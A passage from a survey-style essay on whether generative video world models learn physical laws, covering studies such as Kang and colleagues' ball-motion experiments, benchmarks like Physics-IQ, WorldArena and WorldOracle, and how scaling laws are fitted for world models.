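*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out both positions. Those who think the models learn physics argue that predicting the next frame of juice pouring into water requires some grasp of how liquids mix. Sceptics reply that common patterns are enough to produce realistic video, and that a model that learns only from observation can't distinguish causes from coincidences.

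Realistic clips don't show whether a model has learned physics or is imitating familiar scenes. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) credits Google's Veo 3 with generating a basketball that bounces downstairs, conserves momentum and deforms on impact. But videos of bouncing basketballs are common online, so both sides would expect this clip to look right. The prompt may also contribute. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall only because the prompt described it falling. The two sides disagree about how models handle scenes unlike their training data, and outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on.

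### Simple motions with known laws

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025), Kang, Yue and colleagues avoided this problem by generating all the training videos with a simulator. Each clip showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball flying sideways as it falls. The researchers trained diffusion models with 22 to 310 million parameters from scratch, using 30,000 to 3 million clips of each kind.

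Each model received three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. A program then measured the balls' velocities:

$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t \in T} |v_{i,t} - \hat v_{i,t}|$$

Here $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ is the set of usable frames, $v$ is the velocity measured in the generated clip and $\hat v$ is the true velocity. For constant-speed motion, the simulator's own clips have an error of 0.010 by this measure, so that is about the best a model can do.

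For balls with sizes and speeds inside the training range, the smallest model with the least data had an error of 0.022, and the largest with the most data had 0.012, which is nearly perfect. For balls with sizes or speeds outside that range, the largest model's error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. The medium-sized model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters, larger than any of these, did no better.

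To see how the predictions went wrong, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on very slow and very fast balls, then showed it balls of medium speed. In the model's predictions, these balls sped up or slowed down after the first frames, towards a speed in the training data. When the gap between the slow and fast training speeds was narrower, the model predicted the medium speeds correctly.

In another test, a model trained only on clips of fast balls moving from left to right made slow balls move too fast. When the training data also included mirrored clips, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction. Kang and colleagues think the model had matched the ball to a mirrored clip as the closest example, and call this "case-based" behaviour.

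They also tested which features determine the match. For example, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a red square. It turned into a ball. In all 1,400 tests of colour against shape, the shape changed to fit the colour. Comparing the other features in pairs gave this order:

$$\text{colour} > \text{size} > \text{velocity} > \text{shape}$$

This may be one reason why video generators have trouble keeping an object's shape.

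### New combinations of familiar objects

Scaling helped much more when the objects were familiar and only their combination was new. Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight other object types, which makes 70 possible sets. They kept ten sets out of training and asked people to judge whether the generated videos were physically plausible.

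| Sets in training | Model parameters | Implausible videos, familiar sets | Implausible videos, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 90 million | 3% | 24% |

The model trained on the six sets in the first row had seen every pair of object types together, but it still usually failed on new sets. Each set came with 100,000 clips, so adding sets increased both the amount and the variety of data. Variety is the more likely cause of the improvement, because the models all trained for the same number of steps and their results on familiar sets barely changed.

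I therefore think neither side of the dispute describes these models well.

The model does more than copy whole clips, since it gets 90% of the new sets right. But it has not learned the law of constant motion, because it fails when a ball moves faster than usual.

### What small models can show about large ones

The study doesn't show that large video models get ordinary physics wrong. Its largest model has less than a seventieth of the parameters of MiniMax H3, the video generator behind Dianjing, and was trained only on a few coloured shapes. Internet video includes balls moving at almost every everyday speed, so most ordinary scenes fall inside the training range of a model trained on it, and even the study's small models did well within their own training range.

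The study by Kang and colleagues shows that accurate predictions inside the training range are poor evidence that a model has learned a law, and that adding more data of the same kind doesn't fix this, at least at the scale tested. Pretraining on varied video might lead a model to predict, in general, that things keep moving as they were, but Kang and colleagues couldn't test this because they trained their models from scratch. They argue that people extrapolate easily, but people have seen a lifetime of other motion.

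Some errors had a different cause. When a ball was within a pixel of fitting through a gap, the image didn't contain enough information to tell whether it would pass.

### Three tests for large video models

Researchers can't control what commercial models train on, so they test the models on unusual or matched events. The three tests below measure different things, and only IntPhys 2 has a human score.

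| Test | Best score at release | Latest scores | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2 | 57.5% (June 2025) | About 55–68%, using classifiers trained on the models' internal values (June 2026) | People 96.4%, chance 50% |
| Physics-IQ | 29.5 (January 2025) | 43.8 from an image, 59.7 from a clip (June 2026) | Second real recording 100 |
| WorldModelBench | 8.82 (February 2025) | 9.27 (June 2026) | Maximum 10 |

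*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones. Its 1,416 videos, made with Unreal Engine, cover four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move without jumps and don't pass through each other.

The videos come in groups of four. In one group, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick blocks the path, the ball should bounce off, and rolling straight through is impossible. Without the brick, rolling straight on is normal and a sudden turn is impossible. Each movement is possible in one video and impossible in another, so a model can't do well just by rating sudden turns as unlikely.

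For models that predict video, the score depends on surprise, an idea from research on infants, who look longer at events they don't expect. A program measures how far the model's predictions are from what happens next, and the impossible video should produce a larger error than the possible one. Multimodal language models instead answer a question about whether a video is plausible.

When the benchmark was released, the best model was Meta's V-JEPA 2, which scored 57.5% in the best of several settings. On a harder set with hidden answers, it scored 56.4%, compared with 92.4% for people. An earlier V-JEPA had scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys, which has much simpler scenes. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related test in which a model has to match sounds to physical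 events. Google's Gemini 4 Argon averaged 65.3% on the test's simpler tasks. People scored between 84% and 99% across its scenarios.

A model might contain knowledge that its predictions don't reveal. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal values of video models to look for this knowledge. On IntPhys 2, the classifiers were right only about 55% to 68% of the time, so a failure to use hidden knowledge doesn't fully explain the models' poor predictions.

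**Physics-IQ** tests whether a model can continue a video of a real experiment. Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 setups, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the way, twice each from three angles. The model receives either one frame or the first three seconds, usually with a description that doesn't reveal the outcome, and generates the next five seconds.

A program marks the pixels where something moves and compares them with the recording. It calculates three overlaps, for where things move, where and when they move, and where and how much they move. It also calculates the mean squared difference in pixel values (MSE):

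$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\text{overlap}_k^{\text{model}}}{\text{overlap}_k^{\text{second take}}} - \left(\text{MSE}^{\text{model}} - \text{MSE}^{\text{second take}}\right)$$

The score is usually multiplied by 100. Two real takes never match perfectly, so models are scored relative to the second take. For example, if a model's overlap is 43.9% and the second take's is 66.4%, the model gets 43.9/66.4, or 66%, for that part.

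The latest scores in the table, from the larger version of *Cosmos 3*, rise to 48.9 and 63.4 when another model picks the best of several attempts. This is clear progress since 2025, but the score also depends on things other than physics. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. After corrections and a change to the scoring, six models that started from one image scored between 25 and 35.

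These other effects can be large. With the original descriptions, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025 but only 12.7 in April 2026. Better descriptions raised the April score to 25.3, largely by stopping unwanted camera movement. A moving camera changes pixels all over the image, so the program detects motion everywhere even if every object behaves correctly.

The test can also give blurry videos better scores than realistic ones. Suppose a ball is equally likely to land one metre to the left or right of a post. A good model generates each outcome half the time, so half its videos are two metres off and its average squared error is 2. A model that always draws a blur at the post is always one metre off, so its average squared error is 1.

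*What One Sample Cannot See* (Li and Wang, 2026) corrects for this by generating two videos per scene, taking their average distance to the recording, and subtracting half the distance between them. With ordinary instead of squared distances, the good model gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the blur gets 1 − 0 = 1, so the good model ranks higher. Cutting the denoising steps of the video model CogVideoX from 50 to 2 raised its official score from 30.1 to 35.6 but lowered its corrected score from 0.737 to 0.607. The corrected score fell for all five models tested. An effect of this size probably can't explain the whole rise since 2025, but it makes a five-point lead hard to interpret.

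**WorldModelBench** (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a generated video looks wrong to a viewer. Its 350 tasks cover areas such as driving, robotics and animation. A video can earn three points for following the instruction, two for general quality and five for physics. It loses a physics point if objects move without a cause, deform strangely, pass through each other or defy gravity, or if fluids flow unnaturally. People judged the original 14 models, and Li and colleagues trained a small model on those people's votes to judge later ones.

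Scores on the physics part leave little room for improvement. Even the lowest-scoring model at release got 0.94 out of 1 for gravity. *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) gives newer results, in which Kling 2.6 scores a perfect 5 for physics but only 1.59 out of 3 for following instructions. A model has few chances to break a physical law in a video where little happens.

Sora 2 gets 4.84 out of 5 for physics in the same report, but only 26.5 out of 100 on the corrected Physics-IQ. The two results are compatible because a generated domino chain can look natural and still fall differently from the real one.

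### Physics in interactive and robot models

Interactive simulators vary far more. *WorldRoamBench* scores Genie 3 at 61.5 out of 100 for mechanics in first-person scenes, the open model Lyra 2.0 at 4.8, and several others at 0. Yet Lyra 2.0 has the best scores for optics and 3D consistency, so a model can evidently produce realistic reflections and stable walls without making objects respond properly to a push.

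*WorldPhy* (2026) gives MiniMax H3 an average of 6.94 out of 7 in views from a robot's head, but 5.99 in views from its wrist, which often show contact best. *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on one physical concept at a time and concluded that none was consistent enough to generate reliable interactions.

### Do larger models reason better?

*Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with videos of a 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube. The model is given a solved cube and a list of nine moves, and has to generate a video of the moves. Only three faces are visible, so it must keep track of stickers that turn out of view. There are about 46 billion possible sequences and the models trained on at most 8 million videos, so they can't rely on copying a matching clip from training.

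Guo and colleagues trained models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured how often the models got all 12 visible stickers correct after a move, and measured compute in petaflop-days (a quadrillion calculations per second for a day).

| Model | Compute (petaflop-days) | Completely correct frames |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | About 0.1 | 44.6% |
| 1 billion parameters | About 0.1 | 0.3% |
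| 1 billion parameters | 3.14 | 83.7% |

Larger models reach higher accuracy, but only with much more compute. With little compute, a smaller model is far better. Most of the compute goes into getting the cube's stickers right. In one example, a 270-million-parameter model could draw a convincing cube early in training, but needed about 17 times as much compute to get all the visible colours right.

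The cube's rules are easy to learn. A network with only 2.8 million parameters, working with lists of sticker colours instead of images, was right 94% of the time after 20 moves. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a 20-million-parameter video model to predict the sticker colours as well. Its accuracy rose from 31.1% to 67.3%, about the same as a 550-million-parameter model that used 30 times as much compute. This method requires someone who knows which facts matter and has labels for them, which is easy for a cube but hard for a kitchen. The cube also has a few exact rules that the training videos cover completely, so this result is closer to Kang and colleagues' tests on new combinations than to their tests on unfamiliar speeds.

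### Uses that don't need exact laws

A simulator can be useful without modeling physics exactly. V-JEPA 2 is barely better than chance on IntPhys 2, yet its robot version usually succeeds in picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. The robot version can check each short prediction against a new camera image.

Exact physics is also unnecessary when errors are harmless, as in most games, or affect all options about equally, as in RoboWorld's ranking of robot policies. A policy can also learn which object to pick up without perfectly simulated cloth.

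Exact behaviour matters more when the result depends on a force, a narrow contact or a precise distance, and when the situation is outside the training data. Safety tests often involve both. A car braking equally hard needs four times the distance to stop from 100 km/h as from 50. If a driving simulator were trained only on braking from up to 50 km/h and made a faster car behave like those in its training data, as Kang and colleagues' models did with balls, the simulated car could stop well short of an obstacle that the real car would hit.

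## Do benchmark scores show that a simulator is useful?

Suppose a robot has to lift a mug, and a planning program uses a world model to compare two movements. Movement A closes the gripper on the handle and actually lifts the mug 80% of the time. Movement B stops a centimetre short and lifts it 10% of the time. Most of the training recordings end with a lifted mug, so the model shows the mug rising in 85% of its videos of A and 90% of its videos of B. All the videos are equally sharp, and the program wrongly chooses B. Another model makes blurry videos, in which the mug rises 60% of the time for A and 20% for B. With this model the program correctly chooses A, even though both rates are wrong.

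A pixel-based score can still rank the sharp model above the blurry one even when the sharp model predicts the wrong outcome. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and, in a failed grasp, the sharp model draws the mug in the air instead of on the table. If its squared error is 0.05 over the affected 2% of the image and 0.0001 elsewhere, its mean squared error is about 0.0011, which gives a PSNR of 29.6 decibels. If the blurry model puts the mug in the right place but has a squared error of 0.002 everywhere, its PSNR is only 27.0 decibels.

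Appearance tests score the video itself. Action-following tests check whether each command has the right effect, and long tests give small errors time to compound. Decision tests use the model to choose, train or rank something, then measure how well the result works outside the model.

### Video scores and robot tasks

In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested world models on both appearance and decisions, using simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. For each of 14 models, they averaged 16 measures of its videos, including sharpness, smoothness of motion and accuracy of depth, into one video score. They then tested six of the models in two roles. In the first, each model generated 25 training examples per task for the robot policy $\pi_{0.5}$. In the second, the model generated a video of the task being done, and another network converted the video into motor commands.

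The video score correlated at 0.825 with people's ratings of the videos, 0.600 with the value of the generated training data, and 0.360 with planning success. The table gives the sharpness measure and the average success rates on two tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell.

| Model | Image quality (0 to 1) | Policy trained on its videos | Planning with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | 0.46 | 58% | 20.5% |
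| Vidar | 0.41 | 33% | 10.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.39 | 28% | 16% |
| RoboMaster | 0.35 | 37.5% | 14% |
| TesserAct | 0.33 | 18% | 18% |
| Genie Envisioner | 0.23 | 14% | 15% |

The policy succeeded 3.5% of the time without extra training and 71.5% of the time after extra training on real data. In this table, sharper models tended to make better training data (a correlation of about 0.83), but sharpness was only weakly correlated with planning performance (about 0.18). With 16 possible measures, one strong correlation could easily be due to chance.

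Six models are too few to estimate these correlations well. The 95% confidence interval for the planning correlation of 0.360 runs from about −0.64 to 0.91 by the standard formula, so the true correlation could be strongly positive or even negative. TesserAct has the same results in both roles, 1% on one task and 35% on the other. This may be a coincidence or a copying mistake, and one wrong entry among six could change the correlation a lot.

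The individual measures show more clearly how a video can look plausible but get the arm's motion wrong. An AI judge gave Google's Veo 3.1 the best scores of all 14 models for following instructions and for plausible contact. But on a measure of how closely the arm's path matched the reference recording, Veo 3.1 scored 0.12 and Ctrl-World scored 0.48. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Veo, which had only a text instruction, while Ctrl-World had the motor commands.

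The name of a measure can also mislead. WorldArena's "action following" score rises as the videos produced from different instructions differ more, whether or not the differences are correct. Ctrl-World has one of the lowest scores, 0.02. Yet when Shang and colleagues used Ctrl-World to evaluate five policies, its results closely tracked those of the conventional simulator. It overestimated the policies' success, although it had underestimated success in its own developers' tests.

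*World-in-World* (2025) reports a similar finding from four environments in which agents planned with a model and then acted. Good visual quality alone didn't guarantee that the agents succeeded, and how well the model could be controlled mattered more.

### Comparing predictions with real robots

WorldArena's tasks take place in a conventional simulator. For *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead recorded real robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. This is the benchmark on which Dianjing was compared with GE-Sim 2.0 at predicting the results of recorded actions.

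Most of the 335 recordings last about two minutes and contain several attempts. In the recordings of human-controlled actions, about 40% of the attempts fail, so a model that always shows success will often be wrong. An AI judge checks each attempt's outcome against a list of facts, such as whether the gripper is holding the cup. Other programs score the positions of the arm and objects, the appearance of the contact area, and the match with several camera views. The combined measures agreed with people's preferences in 88% to 93% of comparisons.

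Duan and colleagues tested seven models. These are the results for the five that they ran on AgiBot's G2 robot, from 0 to 100:

| Model | Correct outcome, first 30 seconds | Correct outcome, whole recording | Correct position, first 30 seconds | Correct position, whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
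| Cosmos 3 Nano | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |

The length of the test changes the ranking. Cosmos 3 Nano is second for position after 30 seconds but fourth over the whole recording.

Following the arm and predicting the outcome are also partly separate abilities. When a learned policy had controlled the robot, GE-Sim 2.0 scored far higher than IRASim for position (79 against 52). IRASim scored slightly higher for outcomes (62 against 57), but that difference is within the margin of error.

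A model can get some outcomes right by accident, because each fact is a yes-or-no question. In the tests with human hands, JointControlVideo's position score fell from 57 over the first 30 seconds to 24 over the whole recording, while its outcome score stayed at about 56. A model is unlikely to predict grasps correctly with the hand in the wrong place, so many of the facts, such as a towel still lying on the table after a failed attempt, probably hold whatever the model does. The score of a model that never moves anything would be a useful baseline.

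The size of a model's lead also depends on the robot. GE-Sim 2.0 led the next-best model by 19.9 points on the AgiBot G2 but by only 6.8 on another robot, YAM. Its base model was trained on data from an earlier AgiBot robot, and several of the benchmark's authors work at AgiBot. All the models replay recorded actions, so WorldOracle tests whether they predict the consequences of actions but doesn't test any decisions based on those predictions.

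### Walking through generated worlds

Interactive simulators are harder to compare because they have different controls. *iWorld-Bench* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) defines 81 basic movements and translates each into every model's own controls. It has 4,900 tasks of six types, including memory tests, and uses nine measures of visual quality, action-following and memory. Of the 14 models tested, seven take camera coordinates, five take text and two take key presses or similar codes. All 81 movements change only the viewpoint, so a model could score very well even if it can't simulate actions such as opening a door.

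Most interactive benchmarks use videos of only about 5 to 10 seconds, according to *WorldRoamBench*, whose own tests last 10 to 60 seconds. In longer tests, a fixed list of commands is a problem because it leads to different places if one model's camera moves twice as far per key press as another's.

*PlayWorld*, a benchmark that Kaixin Ding and colleagues released in August 2026, uses agents as players and gives them long objectives to complete. It is unrelated to the robot world model of the same name in an earlier section. An agent can correct its course as it goes, which makes models with different controls easier to compare, but a failure may come from the agent rather than the model. Wang and colleagues checked for this in WorldProbe, where an agent also steers. When they removed the time limit, their agent kept exploring one model's world far beyond the usual three minutes, so it was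 evidently capable of longer runs.

*LongWM-Bench* (2026), released in November, gives separate scores for appearance, consistency, physics, control and how well places stay the same when revisited. The separate scores show a gap that an overall average would hide. Ten of the 12 models scored between 60 and 70 for visual quality, but when a process in the scene had to keep developing, eight scored below 20 and the best scored only 35.7.

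The benchmark also compares each return to a place with both the original view and the previous return. For 10 of the 11 models scored this way, the place looked more like the previous return than the original view. The models seem to repeat their earlier errors, so a test that compares only successive visits would make their memory look better than it is.

### Planning with simulated futures

*World Reasoning Arena* (2026), or WR-Arena, tests whether a world model helps another AI system plan. OpenAI's o3 looks at a scene and proposes several actions, the world model simulates each one, and o3 chooses the action whose result looks closest to the goal. This repeats until the goal is reached or the planning budget runs out. People then judge whether the plan succeeded.

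The benchmark compares the results with those of o3 planning alone. The sample is small, so the differences are easier to interpret as numbers of tasks than as percentages:

| World model | Household tasks (of 15) | Tabletop tasks (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| PAN | +4 | +11 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −1 | +5 |
| Cosmos 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Cosmos 1 | +1 | −1 |

Only PAN clearly helped. Its developers also wrote the benchmark, which is a reason for caution, but the people who judged the tabletop tasks didn't know which model they were judging. The tabletop result is better evidence than the household result, which depends on four tasks.

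WR-Arena also measures how well eight systems follow instructions and stay consistent. The commercial video generator MiniMax scored highest for following instructions, with 72.3 for actions by a character or vehicle and 51.7 for changes to the surroundings, such as rain. But WR-Arena has no planning results for MiniMax or the other commercial generators, so it can't show whether the models with the best pictures would help o3 plan.

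In a test of nine successive actions, PAN was the most consistent model only from the fourth action onwards. WAN 2.1's consistency fell from about 90% to 30%. As in WorldOracle, a shorter test would have given a different ranking.

### Questions about a whole environment

A successful plan tests only the part of an environment it passes through. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a learner understands the rest. It compares this understanding to a regular cook's knowledge of a kitchen, which lets the cook judge how the food in a covered pot is cooking, notice that someone has moved the knives, and plan a meal.

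The AutumnBench benchmark has 43 small grid worlds. The learner first explores a world with no goal or reward, and can restart it as often as it likes. It then gets one of three tasks in a changed version of that world: fill in hidden parts of a final image, report when the rules changed, or reach a given arrangement of objects. The score depends only on what the learner does, so people, language models and other agents can take the same test.

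Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five leading AI models on the 129 tasks. People did much better, which the researchers attributed to the way people explored and revised their beliefs. But those models date from 2025, and the gap may well be smaller now. Newer language models have reached perfect scores on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, which also require a player to discover the rules of a grid world.

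AutumnBench tests how well an agent learns a world model, which is different from testing a finished simulator. A similar test of a street simulator would need an exact copy of the street in which researchers could change the rules.

### A ladder from pictures to decisions

Yu and colleagues rank such tests on an eight-level ladder. Higher levels give more direct evidence that a model is useful for making decisions.

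| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does the video look realistic? | Image quality, people's preferences |
| L1 | Does it match a recording kept out of training? | PSNR and other comparisons of images |
| L2 | Does it fit the instruction? | Scores from an AI judge |
| L3 | Is it physically plausible? | Tests of gravity, contact and hidden objects |
| L4 | Do different actions have the right different effects? | Several actions from the same start |
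| L5 | Does the model predict success or reward correctly? | Predicted and real success rates |
| L6 | Does it rank policies correctly? | Correlation with real results |
| L7 | Does using it lead to better decisions? | Success of policies or plans made with it |

L4 is the first level at which a model can't do well just by continuing the recordings in a typical way. The sharp model in the mug example could score highly from L0 to L2 and still fail from L4 up. WorldOracle's outcome score is mainly evidence for L4 and L5, while WR-Arena's planning test is at L7.

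The levels don't form a strict sequence. V-JEPA 2 produces no pictures, so most image measures don't apply to it, but it can plan a robot's movements. Success at L7 is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the learning algorithm, the reward predictor and the training data as well as the world model.

Yu and colleagues looked at about 40 works that use world models for decisions or as a source of robot training data. The works most often reported levels L1 and L7, and many reported only those two, which leaves it unclear how much the world model contributed to the final result. Only about a dozen tested whether the model ranks policies correctly.

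Almost none measured how badly a policy can exploit the model's errors. Yu and colleagues propose an exploitability gap for this:

$$\text{XGap} = \hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$$

The gap is $\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$, where $\hat\pi$ is a policy trained in the model, $\hat J$ is its score there, and $J$ is its score in the real environment. At a temperature of 0.10, Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 *Doom* results give a gap of 2,086 − 193 = 1,893 steps, almost the length of a full game. At 1.15, the gap was 918 − 1,092 = −174 steps, so the policy did better in the real game than in the model.

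For a leaderboard that must use one number, Yu and colleagues suggest setting the score to zero if a model fails at L4, L5 or L6, so that good pictures can't make up for wrongly predicted consequences. Their illustrative thresholds for tabletop robots require a model to put the effects of actions in the right order at least 70% of the time and to rank at least 75% of pairs of policies correctly.

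The full set of tests would be expensive on real robots, so they also describe a smaller one. Researchers would try several actions from the same starting position, compare three to five policies of clearly different strength, and carry out the plans the model rates highest. Few benchmarks so far include this last test, although it would have caught the mistake with the mug.

Other researchers have proposed different ladders, so "Level 2" means little unless the ladder is named. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) proposes one for driving simulators, which also begins at L0, and tries out its lowest three levels on two models, Vista and Epona.

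### Eight abilities of an ordinary simulator

The survey *From Generation to Simulation*, by Wang and colleagues, divides what an ordinary simulator can do into eight abilities: building objects and scenes, computing physics, interaction, control, stability, reporting the state of the world, variety, and measuring results. They labelled each of the 200 works they surveyed with one to three of these abilities as its main contributions.

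The labels show which topics researchers work on, not what the models can do. The survey's overview figure can mislead readers because it marks the three most common labels (control, interaction and stability) as strengths. Eighty works on stability could equally mean that stability is hard to achieve.

Reporting the state of the world is a main contribution of 45 of the 200 works, but only 6 of the 163 systems let a user query object states or physical parameters directly. Much of the other work concerns easier kinds of feedback, such as the agent's own position, extra sensor readings or a reward.

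This missing ability also makes benchmarks less reliable. A tester can't read off where an object is, so WorldOracle has to use one program to outline the objects, another to match them with the generated image, and an AI judge to decide whether the gripper is holding anything. Each of these can make mistakes.

### Why the scores don't yet form a trend

Atari 100k has kept the same games and the same limit on practice since 2019, so the scores of agents from 2019 and 2026 can be compared. Benchmarks for simulators change much faster. *WorldArena 2.0* appeared in May 2026, three months after the original, and added touch, reinforcement learning inside the model and real robots. The additions are sensible, but scores that include them can't be compared with earlier ones.

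*WorldOlympiad 2.0* (2026) is designed to keep changing. Its software uses each failure it finds to update the testing tools, and extends the tests to new tasks and robots while the scoring rules stay fixed. This may stop developers from tuning their models to a fixed set of questions, but anyone comparing an old model with a new one must first rerun the old one. The benchmark's automatic ranking has a correlation of 0.90 with people's ranking, but it covers only five models, and the two rankings differ only in the order of the top two.

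Researchers usually test the models current at the time and rarely go back to older ones. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that differences in test settings limit direct comparison of published results. For example, WR-Arena tested NVIDIA's Cosmos 1 and 2, WorldArena tested Cosmos-Predict 2.5, and WorldOracle and LongWM-Bench tested Cosmos 3. Each benchmark has its own tasks and scale, so the scores can't be plotted as one curve.

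Only WR-Arena allows a direct comparison between two of these generations, and the results are mixed. Cosmos 2 was much better than Cosmos 1 at simulating instructed actions (58.0 against 37.7) and slightly more consistent over many steps (59.2 against 54.0), but its transitions between successive actions were less smooth (17.3 against 31.6). Using Cosmos 2, o3 completed three more tabletop tasks and one fewer household task.

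## Does performance improve predictably with compute and data?

Simulator benchmarks change too quickly for their scores to show a trend, but a research group can look for one itself by training many sizes of one model on the same data and measuring the same error for each. If the errors follow a smooth curve, the group can use it to estimate how well a larger model will do before paying to train it.

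### How to fit a scaling law

A **scaling law** is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its compute, size or data. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations in training. For a transformer with $N$ parameters that processes $D$ tokens, a common estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

so a model with 100 million parameters and 10 billion tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations.

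The same compute could train a model ten times as large on a tenth of the tokens. A model that is too small stops improving before the compute runs out, and one that is too large sees too little data to learn much. Researchers therefore train many sizes, record the error of each at many points during training, and keep only the lowest error at each level of compute. They then fit a curve to these best results, most often a power law with a floor:

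$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the error and $E$ is the **irreducible error**, the part that more compute cannot remove. The rest shrinks as compute grows, at a rate set by $\alpha$. Suppose $E$ is 0.2, the error is now 0.3, and $\alpha$ is 0.15. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part, 0.1, by $10^{-0.15}$, or about 0.71, so the total error falls only to about 0.271.

The last step is to train a larger model that was not used in the fit and compare its error with the curve's prediction. Many curves can pass close to the same few points, so a good fit to the small models is weak evidence about large ones.

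### Curves for driving and gameplay

Hu and colleagues used this method for the driving model GAIA-1 in 2023. They fitted a curve to models with 650,000 to 650 million parameters, all trained with less than a twentieth of the final model's compute. They report that the curve predicted the error of the final 6.5-billion-parameter model "with high accuracy", but give no figure. They also concluded that more data and compute would improve the model substantially.

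Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, studied how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. They used 8.6 years of recorded play from *Bleeding Edge*, the game that Microsoft's WHAM simulates, so their models didn't have to train on the same recording twice. The best division depended on how many codes the tokenizer used for each image:

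| Codes per image | Best model size grows as | Best amount of data grows as | With 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | $C^{0.49}$ | $C^{0.51}$ | Model and data both about 10 times larger |
| 540 | $C^{0.62}$ | $C^{0.37}$ | Model about 17 times larger, data about 5.5 times |

In smaller experiments with robot recordings and five tokenizers, the share of extra compute that should go into model size also rose with the number of codes per image. A developer who changes the tokenizer therefore can't simply reuse the old compute allocation.

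The estimated best model size for a given amount of compute also depends on how researchers fit the curve. Pearce and colleagues preferred to use only the best result at each level of compute, which gave an exponent of 0.62 for the 540-code tokenizer. When they fitted a formula to all the training curves instead, the exponent rose to 0.78. With 100 times the compute, the best model would then be 36 times as large instead of 17 times.

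The researchers tested their curve for the 256-code tokenizer by training a model with 894 million parameters, with about ten times as much compute as any run used to fit the curve. They compared the model with the curve at $1.58 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or about 295 billion tokens, where the model's size and the amount of data were close to the predicted best values. However, they chose this point because the model's error came closest to the prediction there, and a small gap still remained. They think better training settings would have closed the gap.

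In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained driving-video models with 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters in more than 200 runs. They used these runs to predict the error of a 9-billion-parameter model before training it, and the prediction was within 3.6% of the actual error.

The forecast missed by 3.6%, which is about a third of the improvement it predicted. The largest model used to fit the curve had an error of 0.0828, and the curve predicted 0.0746 for the 9-billion-parameter model after the same amount of training. That is an improvement of 0.0082, and the miss was about 0.0027. The forecast was good enough to justify training the model, but it left considerable uncertainty about how much the extra parameters would help.

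Besnier and colleagues also found that training a model for longer reduced its error quickly at first, then hardly at all, as the error approached a minimum that depended on the model's size. This minimum was 0.147 for the smallest model and 0.078 for the one with 1.1 billion parameters. With little compute, longer training therefore helps more than a larger model, but eventually only a larger model helps.

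### RoboJEPA: 22 million to 8 billion parameters

Robot recordings are harder to collect than gameplay, so a robotics team has more to gain from knowing in advance whether a larger model will help. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) is the most thorough study of this question so far. Its models, like Meta's earlier robot planner V-JEPA 2-AC, combine a frozen encoder with a second network, the predictor, that predicts the next embeddings.

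Zholus and colleagues trained predictors of eight sizes, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, on 23 public datasets from 12 types of robot. The datasets contain about 6,700 hours of recorded actions, compared with 62 hours for V-JEPA 2-AC. Training took between $2 \times 10^{19}$ and $9.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which they counted directly instead of using the $6ND$ estimate.

In each test, a model received a starting observation and the robot's recorded actions, then predicted nine steps ahead, using its earlier predictions as input for later ones. The error is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual embeddings. Zholus and colleagues measured it on about 1,000 episodes each from DROID, which contains recordings of a real robot arm, and RoboCasa, which simulates kitchens. None of the scenes had appeared in training.

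They fitted four kinds of curve to the models with up to 2 billion parameters and tested them on the models with 4 and 8 billion. One was the power law with a floor. Another, the second-order power law, lets the exponent change with compute:

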